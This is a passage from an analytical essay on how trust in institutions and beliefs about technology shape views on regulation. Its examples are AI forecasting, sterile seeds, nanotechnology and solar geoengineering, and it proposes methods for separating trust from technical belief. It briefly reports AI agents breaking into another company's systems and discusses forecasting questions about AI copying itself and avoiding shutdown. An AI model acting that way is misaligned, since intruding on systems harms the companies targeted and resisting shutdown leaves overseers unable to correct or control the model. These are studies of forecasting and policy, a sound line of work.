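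This resembles the earlier example of persons A and B, who had the same technical beliefs but voted differently. As with the conservatives in O'Shaughnessy's survey, the difference could come from distrust of regulators or from a dislike of regulation itself. Either way, it suggests that politics can influence experts' views on regulation, at least where the evidence about risk is as uncertain as it was for nanotechnology at the time.

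### Shared policies and shared distrust

Two episodes in the AI debate also help separate trust from technical belief. In one, people with very different forecasts agreed on policies, and in the other they criticised the same company.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The same month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. The two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do and how fast its use will spread, but members of both later wrote a joint article listing what they agreed on, including that companies should be more transparent, outside audits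 are useful and governments need more capacity to follow what the industry is doing.

People with very different technical beliefs can therefore support the same rule. The formula suggests that this is because transparency imposes little burden, and a low K makes a rule worthwhile even to someone who expects little danger. The agreement is weaker evidence about more burdensome rules. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because they expect such attempts to concentrate power, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has a stronger reason to accept that risk. The joint article was also written to find common ground, so we should expect it to contain the policies on which technical belief matters least.

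In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Safety researchers and accelerationists are very unlikely to agree on how dangerous advanced AI will be, but some from each group signed the same complaint.

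Their reasons for distrust may differ as much as their forecasts. A safety researcher might think Anthropic is building something it cannot control, while an accelerationist might think Anthropic exaggerates the danger to bring in rules that hold back its competitors. The safety researcher would probably want stricter regulation of Anthropic, and the accelerationist would probably want less regulation of everybody else. Signing a statement doesn't commit anyone to a law, so we can't tell from the signatures whether distrust of the company would outweigh their technical disagreement if they had to vote on a law.

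## Whether trust counts for more before a technology exists

The people who signed the statement against Anthropic could judge the company by its past actions, but a technology that does not exist yet has no record to judge. It has caused no accidents, and no agency has had the chance to prevent one. One hypothesis is that people instead rely on their existing opinions of the institutions involved. If so, trust should matter most while a capability is hypothetical and less as evidence comes in.

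Simple arithmetic shows why this could be reasonable. Suppose two people guess how often an agency will fail to stop a dangerous use of a future technology. One expects it to fail 10% of the time and the other 50%, and each is as sure as if she had already seen ten cases. Once the technology arrives, the agency fails in six of 30 cases. The trusting person adds these to her imagined ten and counts seven failures in 40, or 17.5%. The distrustful person counts eleven, or 27.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10.

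It shrinks only if both believe the figures. If the distrustful person suspects that ten of the agency's reported successes were failures it covered up, she counts 21 failures in 40, and her estimate rises to 52.5%.

### How people judge distant events

Psychologists have a different reason to expect something similar. Construal level theory holds that people think about near things in concrete detail and about distant things abstractly, whether those things are distant in time or space or merely hypothetical. In *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*, Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010) argue that people therefore rely on their general principles to judge distant policies, but judge near ones partly by the immediate situation.

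Ledgerwood and Trope ran experiments with Shelly Chaiken in which participants expected to discuss a policy with a stranger, such as presuming that everyone consents to donate their organs. Some read that the policy would start in a week and others that it would start in a year. They also saw a comment for or against the policy that the stranger appeared to have written. When participants then gave their opinions privately, they leaned towards the stranger's view only if they had read that the policy would start in a week.

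Later experiments added a scale measuring support for the status quo, which participants had filled in weeks earlier. One item was "In general, the American political system operates as it should", so the scale comes close to measuring institutional trust. In an experiment about universal healthcare, the researchers used a short exercise to get people thinking concretely or abstractly, instead of changing the date. The table shows how strongly each factor predicted whether participants would vote for the policy, with standard errors in brackets.

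| Factor | After thinking concretely | After thinking abstractly |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's opinion | 2.63 (0.75) | −0.27 (0.62) |
| Support for the status quo | −0.31 (0.27) | −0.58 (0.23) |

Ledgerwood and colleagues conclude that abstract thinking makes people rely on their principles. Abstract thinking did reduce the stranger's influence, by 2.9, which is about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the influence of support for the status quo grew by only 0.27, less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.35), so it is uncertain whether abstract thinking also made people rely more on their view of the political system.

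In a related study, people's values correlated at 0.40 with their intentions for the next year and at 0.25 with their intentions for the next week. This fits the theory better, but the study measured values such as benevolence and achievement, not trust. None of these experiments involved a new technology, and presumed consent for organ donation is easy to imagine no matter when it starts.

### Sterile seeds

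In March 1998 the US Patent Office granted Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture a joint patent on a method for making a crop's seeds sterile. The seller would soak the seeds in an antibiotic, which would set off a chain of genetic changes as the plant grew. The farmer would get a normal harvest, but a toxin would kill the embryos in the new seeds, so none would sprout. RAFI, a campaign group that later became the ETC Group, named the method "Terminator".

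Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to sell sterile seeds. In May 2000 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests of the seeds until scientific data justified them, or sales until the ecological and social effects had been assessed. No company has ever sold the seeds.

Some of the arguments were technical. Opponents warned that pollen could blow into a neighbour's field and kill some of the seeds the neighbour meant to save. Supporters said that sterility would stop altered genes from persisting in the wild, and the two sides could both be right. But the main complaint was that farmers who had always saved seed would have to buy it every year, and that a public department had helped a company bring this about.

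That complaint depended on the technology working as advertised, so the two sides largely agreed about what it could do. The company was open about wanting to stop farmers from saving seed, and opponents objected to that aim. They did not need to suspect the company of lying or incompetence. The moratorium addressed their objection partly in scientific terms, but no field test could have reassured a farmer who did not want to buy seed every year.

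### Self-copying machines

The dispute over nanoscale assemblers was much more technical. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He also warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said a machine would need more tiny "fingers" than it had room for to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already build complex molecules without them. Smalley answered in 2003 that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Almost all of this was about chemistry, but Smalley also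 accused Drexler of frightening children, and Drexler thought leading scientists dismissed assemblers partly to protect their funding.

Campaigners were more interested in who would control the technology. In 2003 the ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It discussed self-copying machines but also complained about the power of large companies and the lack of rules for the tiny particles manufacturers were already using.

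The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their 2004 report found no evidence that self-copying machines were possible in the foreseeable future and recommended caution with free nanoparticles. Public argument about grey goo faded, while argument about nanoparticles continued. This doesn't show that trusted scientific bodies settled the matter, because nobody was close to building an assembler and the fear might have faded anyway.

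### Nordmann's objection to "if and then" debates

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought people should never have given such futures so much attention. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes how a sentence can begin with a possibility and end with a duty, as in the claim that if molecular manufacturing were achievable in 20 to 50 years, then we must prepare for global abundance. He says that by the end of such a sentence, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

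He objects to such arguments for three reasons. They depend on credulity, because they leave out the question of whether the "if" is true. They use up scarce ethical concern on remote futures when present developments need it. And some of the questions they raise make no sense, because we cannot judge the lives of beings whose limits differ completely from ours. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* presents the scarcity argument as a point about opportunity cost.

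Nordmann accepts some talk of the future. He contrasts "if and then" with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if warming continues. That warning leads people to examine present evidence and ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it. He also distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from what humans can build, which is in effect what Drexler and Smalley were arguing about.

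His objection suggests another reason why trust might dominate early debates. If everyone assumes the technology will exist, nobody tests that assumption, and people are left to argue only about who would own and control it.

One weakness of the argument from scarcity is that an unlikely disaster can still deserve attention if it would be bad enough. Another is that ethicists who waited for a technology to arrive would have nothing to say to the scientists deciding whether to develop it. Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he regards it as exploratory philosophy that they should not present as applied ethics.

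Nordmann's examples show how hard it is to know which futures to ignore. One was that criminal law would have to hold machines responsible if machine intelligence gave them more agency. Assemblers are still hypothetical, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Nordmann could fairly answer that lawyers in 2007 knew too little about such agents to write useful rules for them.

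### Two cancelled tests of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the leading proposal, aircraft would release tiny particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. According to *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering*, scientists agree that this could slow warming within years, but the paper also lists concerns that it could deplete ozone, add to acid rain and draw effort away from cutting emissions.

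In 2011 British researchers on a project called SPICE planned to hang a hose from a balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield and spray about 150 litres of water. They wanted to know how a much longer hose that could carry particles to the stratosphere might behave. The water posed almost no danger, but the ETC Group and other campaigners opposed the test because of what it might lead to. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a possible conflict of interest from a patent application by people involved in the project.

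Harvard researchers had similar trouble with SCoPEx, a plan to release a small amount of particles from a balloon and study how they behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested equipment without releasing any particles. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues report in *Solar geoengineering* that resistance from Indigenous people and environmentalists stopped it "for now". Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

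In both cases the physical risk of the test was close to zero, so better safety data would have made little difference. Opponents worried about what the research would make possible and who had authorised it. SPICE had an actual conflict of interest, so concern about it did not require a general suspicion of scientists.

### The proposed non-use agreement

In January 2022 Biermann and colleagues proposed that governments agree not to develop or use solar geoengineering on a planetary scale. They make some technical claims, for example that the effects would vary by region and that research may never fully reveal the risks. But their main concern is governance. Somebody would have to decide where to release the particles, how far to cool the planet and for how long, and who should compensate countries that suffered. They consider the existing bodies that might make these decisions and reject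 them all.

- The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions.
- The UN Environment Programme has a limited mandate. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal for it merely to assess geoengineering.
- The Security Council can enforce decisions, but not against its five permanent members, and most countries have no lasting seat on it.

They argue that fair control would require new organisations that could enforce their own decisions and that gave the most vulnerable countries a collective veto. They doubt that powerful countries would ever accept this.

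Here distrust of institutions is an explicit premise of the argument rather than a substitute for a technical belief. Someone could accept every forecast of how well the particles would cool the Earth and still agree with Biermann. The open letter that accompanied the proposal, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, asks governments to deny the technology funding and patents, ban outdoor experiments, refuse to deploy anything others develop, and oppose treating it as a policy option in international bodies.

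But a non-use agreement also relies on governments to keep their word. Biermann and colleagues reply that a coalition of willing countries would be enough to discourage funders and researchers. That may be true, but the coalition would not restrain a country outside it, and Biermann and colleagues call the prospect of one country acting alone "frightening".

Sources disagree about how likely that is. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) says that states and companies are increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. Both could be right, since a race between large powers differs from a rogue deployment.

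The main reply to the proposal comes from Parson and colleagues, whose abstract appears in the University of Waterloo's *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024). They argue that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future leaders of knowledge they might need to limit climate risks. They want to govern research separately from deployment and include more countries in the discussion. Their argument does not refute Biermann's premise, since a person can think that nobody could govern deployment today and still want to know what it would do.

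The same disagreement resurfaced after a UN Environment Programme working paper in May 2026 found that solar geoengineering was not a viable climate response but recommended more research. In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), supporters of the ban object, "More research cannot make an ungovernable technology governable." They want developers to prove that the technology is safe and governable before going ahead. They also note that African environment ministers have called for a non-use mechanism and that Mexico has announced a ban on experiments.

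The main question is therefore whether research can be kept separate from use. Supporters of the ban think that money, patents and careers would create growing pressure to use the technology until somebody did. This is partly a prediction about institutions, and it could be tested against the histories of other technologies. *Solar Geoengineering* (Biermann 2022), a reply to the researcher Holly Buck, is subtitled "No publicly funded research without a plan for global governance", which suggests that a credible plan could change Biermann's mind about funding.

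The debate also involves trust in sources of information. In Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?*, a signatory who had worked on the subject for a decade complains of deeply misleading claims by both supporters and detractors. The later *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreements on Solar Geoengineering* takes distrust for granted. It starts from the premise that nobody can govern the technology fairly and asks how countries might agree not to use it.

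### Kahan's experiment with two kinds of remedy

Biermann fears that the mere prospect of solar geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Kahan's group tested a related idea in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, with about 1,500 people each in the United States and England.

One group read a news story in which scientists called for stricter emission limits. Another read a story in which scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering, with pictures of machines that remove carbon dioxide and a vessel that whitens clouds. A control group read about traffic lights. Everyone then read an article about a study which found that carbon dioxide stays in the air longer than scientists had thought, and rated how valid the study was.

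Kahan's theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will resist climate science less when the proposed remedy reflects well on technology. They did rate a climate study about 0.17 standard deviations higher after a story about geoengineering than after one about emission limits. Egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The two groups' ratings moved closer together, but about half of that change came from egalitarian communitarians becoming more doubtful of the study.

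The two sides were also no closer than in the control group, so the experiment gives little reason to think that mentioning geoengineering reduces the division over climate science. It may show only that calls for emission limits increase that division, at least in the United States.

People also rated whether the scientists behind the study were biased. Those scientists had no connection with the ones proposing a remedy, so the remedy should not have affected people's trust in them. To the extent that it did, people were making the mistake that solution aversion describes. But the researchers measured values rather than trust in institutions, and they did not compare a hypothetical remedy with an existing one.

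People who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, by 0.13 on the researchers' scale. This counts against the fear that ordinary people will become less concerned, but Biermann is more worried about oil companies and governments. A former Trump adviser has since given him an example by suggesting that research on the technology could provide a temporary lifeline for fossil fuels (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*).

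### Public opinion of solar geoengineering

Few people know enough about solar geoengineering to have a settled opinion. Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* cites surveys in which 75% of Austrians and over 65% of people in the United Kingdom had never heard of releasing particles in the stratosphere. If the hypothesis is right, people's answers to survey questions about it should depend heavily on trust.

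Some results suggest that trust counts for more before a technology exists. Brutschin (2024) reports surveys in 30 countries on ten technologies for removing carbon dioxide or reflecting sunlight. People in richer countries were more sceptical of these technologies and trusted industry less. But they were also less confident that science and technology could address climate change, and expected it to harm them less. Confidence in science and technology is close to a technical belief, and expected harm is a perceived risk, so a comparison of countries cannot show that trust is responsible for the scepticism.

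Trust also affects who people want in charge. IIASA, an international research institute, summarises a survey of 22,222 people in 22 countries that found high trust in scientists on this subject, and less in politicians. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,076 Americans in which more people opposed research than supported it, but there was a strong preference for having universities do it. Beliefs about the technology don't easily explain that preference, because the particles would behave the same way whoever released them. Meanwhile, Buck notes that foundations announced more than $100 million for research in two years, but public funding on the scale the US National Academies recommended did not appear.

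Technical beliefs also matter, even for a technology this unfamiliar. *Exposure to climate change information* cites an earlier survey in several countries, in which people who expected solar geoengineering to be effective and easy to carry out supported it more. In *Not Yet Partisan* (Policy & Politics, 2026), Koski and Manson use cultural values to explain Americans' attitudes before the parties have taken fixed sides. This fits the psychologists' idea that people judge remote things by general values. But none of these studies followed the same people as the technology became more familiar, which is the change the hypothesis is about.

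### Bans and permits in the United States

Some American states have banned solar geoengineering for reasons quite different from Biermann's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which opposes the bans, lists Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida as the three states that have passed them. In the latest legislative session, lawmakers in 29 states introduced 70 such bills, and one became law. Florida's law prohibits releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, weather or intensity of sunlight, although nobody was doing so there.

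The federation blames the theory that aircraft are secretly spraying the population with chemicals ("chemtrails"). For someone who believes this, the capability already exists, so c is 1. Her belief is about a technical fact, but it presumably rests on distrust, since she has to think that officials and scientists are hiding the spraying. A professor who signed the non-use letter and a voter who fears chemtrails could both support a ban on outdoor experiments. The professor accepts that the technology doesn't exist yet, and his distrust is a reason to oppose it, whereas distrust has led the voter to believe that it is already in use. Evidence that the air is clean might change the voter's mind if she believed whoever tested it, but it would be irrelevant to the professor.

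In the summer of 2026, a company called Rainmaker tested cloud seeding, a way of producing rain, near Homer on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula without local people knowing beforehand. They were angry, and on 20 October the borough passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls it the first such permit law in the world and says that Americans prefer strict oversight to a ban by 8 to 1. That figure is hard to reconcile with Buck's finding that more people oppose research than support it, though some opponents may settle for oversight when a survey offers it.

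Distrust can drive disputes about old technologies too. Cloud seeding has been used since the 1940s, yet people in Homer complained that nobody had told them, the same complaint PABE's focus groups made about GM food.

Some people interested in solar geoengineering are now discussing it in private. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, Hiar (2026) reports that American and European policymakers are considering the technology but will not yet say so in public, according to two former government insiders. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. There may be good reasons to talk privately about a subject that attracts conspiracy theories, but secrecy is likely to feed those theories, and it also gives people who don't believe them a reason for distrust.

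### How well the cases support the hypothesis

Complaints about institutions appeared in all three disputes before the technology worked. This shows that trust can matter early, but the cases give little support for the hypothesis that it matters more then than later. The argument between Drexler and Smalley was mostly about chemistry. The dispute over sterile seeds was about a company's aims and had little to do with its honesty or competence. In Kahan's 2006 survey on nanotechnology, which was new to most people, confidence in government regulation was almost unrelated to perceived risk.

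The choice of cases also biases the evidence towards the hypothesis. People study disputes that lasted, and disputes about trust probably last longer, because an experiment can end an argument about whether something works but not one about who should control it. For example, if 10 of 50 mainly technical disputes over future technologies and 40 of 50 disputes mainly about trust were still going a decade later, a historian who studied only those would find that 80% were about trust, although only half were at the start.

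The three cases are also not independent, because the ETC Group (formerly RAFI) campaigned against all three. Its view of large companies presumably carried over from seeds to nanotechnology to the climate, which is some evidence that people bring existing distrust to new technologies. But this evidence is about one small organisation, and only a general survey could show that the public does the same.

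### What should happen as AI capabilities arrive

AI offers a better test because its capabilities arrive one at a time, so some already exist while others are still hypothetical. If people rely on trust because they have no track record to judge by, trust should now matter less in disagreements about AI agents that break into computers, since OpenAI's agents have done it. It should matter as much as before in disagreements about AI that nobody can switch off, which is still hypothetical.

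The earlier example of A, B and C at first suggests that trust counts for more once the technology exists. A and C trusted the regulator and B did not, while C thought the capability was unlikely to arrive. If it arrives, c becomes 1 for all three. A's and C's figures rise to 6, so both now support the rule, while B's rises only to 1. The three disagreed about both the technology and the regulator before the capability arrived, but now they disagree only about the regulator, so trust explains all of their disagreement.

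Combining this with the example of the two people who watched the agency handle 30 cases gives a more complicated prediction. Trust may count for more when a capability arrives, because people no longer argue about whether it is possible. It should then count for less as regulators and companies build up a record, but only if people believe the record. Meanwhile, opinions of particular bodies, such as the agency that handled the last incident, should replace general feelings about "the government" or "Big Tech".

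With AI, that record may build up slowly. A capability can exist inside a company for months before the public hears of it, and even then outsiders may have to rely on a redacted report, as they did with METR's assessment of Anthropic. They still have to decide how far to trust the source long after the company's staff know the capability exists.

A regular survey could track these changes. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a daily survey of American adults that asks whether they support further AI development. It also measures their willingness to take risks, which correlates with support, and their trust in other people. The study suggests that trust in institutions might be a more fruitful measure. If the survey added questions about particular regulators and companies, and about rules for particular capabilities, researchers could compare the link between trust and support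 before and after each public demonstration. They would also have to ask whether people believed the demonstration. Otherwise, if the link stayed strong, researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted the regulator or did not think the capability had arrived.

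## How forecasters can separate trust from technical belief

A single estimate of AI's danger can mix technical belief with trust, so it is better to ask forecasters to estimate each part separately. For a rule like the Sanders-Casar bill, the procedure could use the terms of the earlier formula as follows.

1. Ask four separate questions: how likely the capability is (c), how likely it is to lead to disaster without the rule (h0) and with it (h1), and what the rule would cost (K).
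2. Fix how to judge each answer. For the capability, this means naming a test, a date and somebody to decide whether a model has passed.
3. Name the institution that would enforce the rule, and describe its powers and budget.
4. Collect the answers in order, starting with the capability, before the forecaster has heard about any rule.
5. Ask all four questions again with a different institution, and leave everything else unchanged.

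The new institution should change h1 and probably K. It should hardly affect c or h0, which assumes there is no rule. If a forecaster first gives the capability a 50% chance, then lowers that to 30% after reading that a new Cabinet department would police it, she needs to explain the difference.

A forecaster's answer may change by chance when she is asked again with a different institution, so some people should answer twice with the same institution to measure this variation. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent. Using separate groups that each read about one institution avoids this problem, but the groups have to be large. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study needs about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point shift.

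Few expert surveys on AI could separate trust from technical belief. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts are scarce and that few know both AI development and the fields where AI might do harm. Some participants wanted to test whether AI models could stand in for the experts. A model could answer a survey hundreds of times, but its answers would not show which institutions the experts trust.

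It is hard to specify how forecasts will be judged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the expert panel described earlier, needed revising because of an error over a question that asked forecasters to predict other people's judgements. The difference between predicting a capability and predicting a verdict on it matters when forecasters distrust the judges. Someone who thinks a capability will arrive, but expects the judges to deny it, will give a lower forecast for the verdict than for the capability.

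### Two recent studies of AI safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* came close to separating the parts in this way. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round their safety rules and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

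The experts therefore thought that the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But the scenario doesn't name an agency that would check whether companies did what was required. Asking the experts again with a named agency would show how much of the reduction depends on trust in that agency.

The study also shows why c should have its own question. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An expert who learns this should raise her forecast of AI capabilities, but she has no reason to change her estimate of how well DNA screening works.

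For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if governments and organisations carried on as they were, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

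The wording also requires experts to assume that governments act sensibly, so an expert who doubts that any government would do so cannot record that doubt. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore shows what experts think good policy could achieve, but it is weak evidence of what they expect from any real regulator.

### Dividing a disagreement into shares

Once two people have answered the questions separately, they can work out how much of their disagreement comes from each part. Person A from the earlier example puts c at 0.5 and thinks the rule would cut the chance of disaster by 0.06. Person D puts c at 0.1 and thinks the rule would cut it by 0.01. With a loss of 100, A expects the rule to prevent a loss of 3 and D expects it to prevent 0.1, so the gap is 2.9.

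Forecasters can divide the gap by starting with A's numbers and replacing them with D's one at a time. Because the numbers are multiplied together, the share of the gap due to each one depends on which is replaced first, so the fair method is to average the results from both orders.

| Order | Due to capability | Due to institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace c first | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Replace the harm reduction first | 0.4 | 2.5 |
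| Average | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The disagreement between A and D is split almost evenly between their views of the technology and their views of the rule. If the rule costs 2, A supports it and D opposes it. Adopting only A's view of the technology would raise D's figure to 0.5, and adopting only A's view of the rule would raise it to 0.6, so D would have to change his mind about both to support the rule.

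The label "institutions" can also be misleading, because D's harm reduction of 0.01 could have two explanations. He might expect a 10% chance of disaster without the rule and 9% with it, because he thinks the regulator is nearly useless. Or he might expect 2% and 1%, because he thinks the AI would obey its operators anyway. The second belief is largely technical, so the procedure includes both h0 and h1, not just the difference between them.

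*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to break down a real disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast what would happen to the American economy in each case. The researchers then broke down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how much the forecasts differed.

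Disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 16.1% of the variance in the 69 economists' forecasts of economic growth for 2030, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty, so about 98% of the disagreement between economists was about AI's effects.

That figure is probably too high. "Rapid progress" covered research, coding and robots together, so two economists could picture different machines. The analysis also merged the slow and moderate cases, so if two forecasts differed because one economist expected slow progress and the other moderate, it counted that as a disagreement about effects. The median growth forecasts for those two cases were 2.0% and 2.6%, a difference probably too small to reverse the result. The figure also doesn't measure trust, because "effects" includes how quickly businesses adopt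 AI as well as how governments respond.

The same survey asked people to estimate the effects of six policies and say whether they supported them. Economists expected a government job guarantee to keep more people in the labour force than any of the other five policies, yet only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. The two groups' economic forecasts differed much less. The economists may have objected to the cost or the principle of a job guarantee, or doubted that the government could run one. Karger and colleagues did not vary who would run the programme, so their results cannot separate these reasons.

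### Finding questions that could change minds

Dividing the gap between two people's forecasts into parts shows where they disagree, but not what evidence would help resolve the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to look for such evidence in their debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI.

*Value of information* measures how far the answer to a question is likely to move one person's forecast. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 25%, but the average size of the change is about 7.5 points. The researchers calculate the measure on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than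 one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the question is about 5% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer to a question is likely to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The best question in the study was whether METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The table shows how the answer would change the forecasts of catastrophe by Blake, the sceptic from the recorded conversation, and Yael, a concerned participant.

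| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a yes was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely, which the study combined into 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the average gap between the two after the answer is known at 21.5 points, though the rounded figures in the table give about 21.7. A yes, the alarming answer, would push them further apart. They would get closer only if the answer was no and Yael became a little less worried.

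Good questions of this kind are rare for a general reason. A person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So if two people agree on how likely a yes is, they cannot expect the gap between their forecasts, in percentage points, to shrink, unless the answer might change which of them has the higher forecast. The best candidates are therefore events that one side expects and the other does not.

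In disputes about trust, forecasters should write some questions about institutions and some about capabilities, and compare the results. In the study, a question about whether the government would adopt a package of proposed AI policies was among those most likely to widen the gap. Every concerned participant would worry less if it did, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change. A question about how well a regulator had performed might work better, because both sides could learn from an agency's failure to catch a dangerous model.

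Finding good questions takes work. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, although this is based on ratings from only eight superforecasters.

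Even a good list can miss what matters to a particular person. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's way of breaking down the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Someone like Salvaggio, who worries more about companies than about runaway machines, could write the questions, and someone like Scholz could answer them. If Scholz's answers were still alarming, they would know their disagreement did not come from how Salvaggio had framed the problem.

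### When a conditional forecast misleads

A forecast of what will happen if a law passes is different from a forecast of the law's effects. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains the distinction using vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so the difference in death rates greatly overstates the vitamin's effect.

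AI laws have the same problem, because politicians are more likely to pass them when AI looks dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will look dangerous by 2030.

| | AI looks alarming | AI looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster with the law | 12% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster without it | 20% | 2% |

The law cuts the danger by at least 40% in either case. Yet a forecaster who believed every number in this table should put the chance of disaster at 10.8% if the law passes and 5.3% if it doesn't. Someone who mistook these figures for h1 and h0 would conclude that the law doubles the risk, and might accuse the forecaster of irrational hostility to regulators.

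Choosing at random removes the problem, because the choice then gives no information about what was chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets in which people bet on whether scientific findings will hold up when somebody repeats the study. The organisers might give every study a 5% chance of selection and multiply the winnings on selected studies by 20, to give traders a reason to take every study seriously. Congress will not choose AI laws at random, so the practical alternative is to ask people to imagine that the law passed for reasons unrelated to the danger, much as Karger and colleagues told participants to ignore the conditions under which each policy might pass. Nobody can check such a forecast, however, because the imagined world does not occur.

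### Protected conclusions and distant dates

Splitting a forecast into separate estimates also gives people more ways to protect a conclusion. Someone determined to oppose a bill can lower c, and if new evidence forces her to raise it again, she can raise K too. It is a warning sign if her estimates keep changing but her verdict stays the same. Recording all the estimates before anyone multiplies them makes such adjustments harder.

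Another safeguard is to give the questions to different people. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), members of the public rate scenarios of harm before and after the researchers rewrite them to include a policy, and a panel of experts separately rates the policy's cost, so no single person controls the whole result. But the analyst still chooses how much weight to give the severity of a harm (65% in the study) and the number of people affected (35%), and whoever rewrites the scenario has to assume how well the policy works. Distrust of the regulator could affect that assumption without any rater noticing.

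Forecasts for 2100 raise a different problem, because no participant will be alive to receive a prize for accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. This gives them a reason to think hard now. However, if they all trust or distrust regulators without good reason, the method will reward them for repeating that view.

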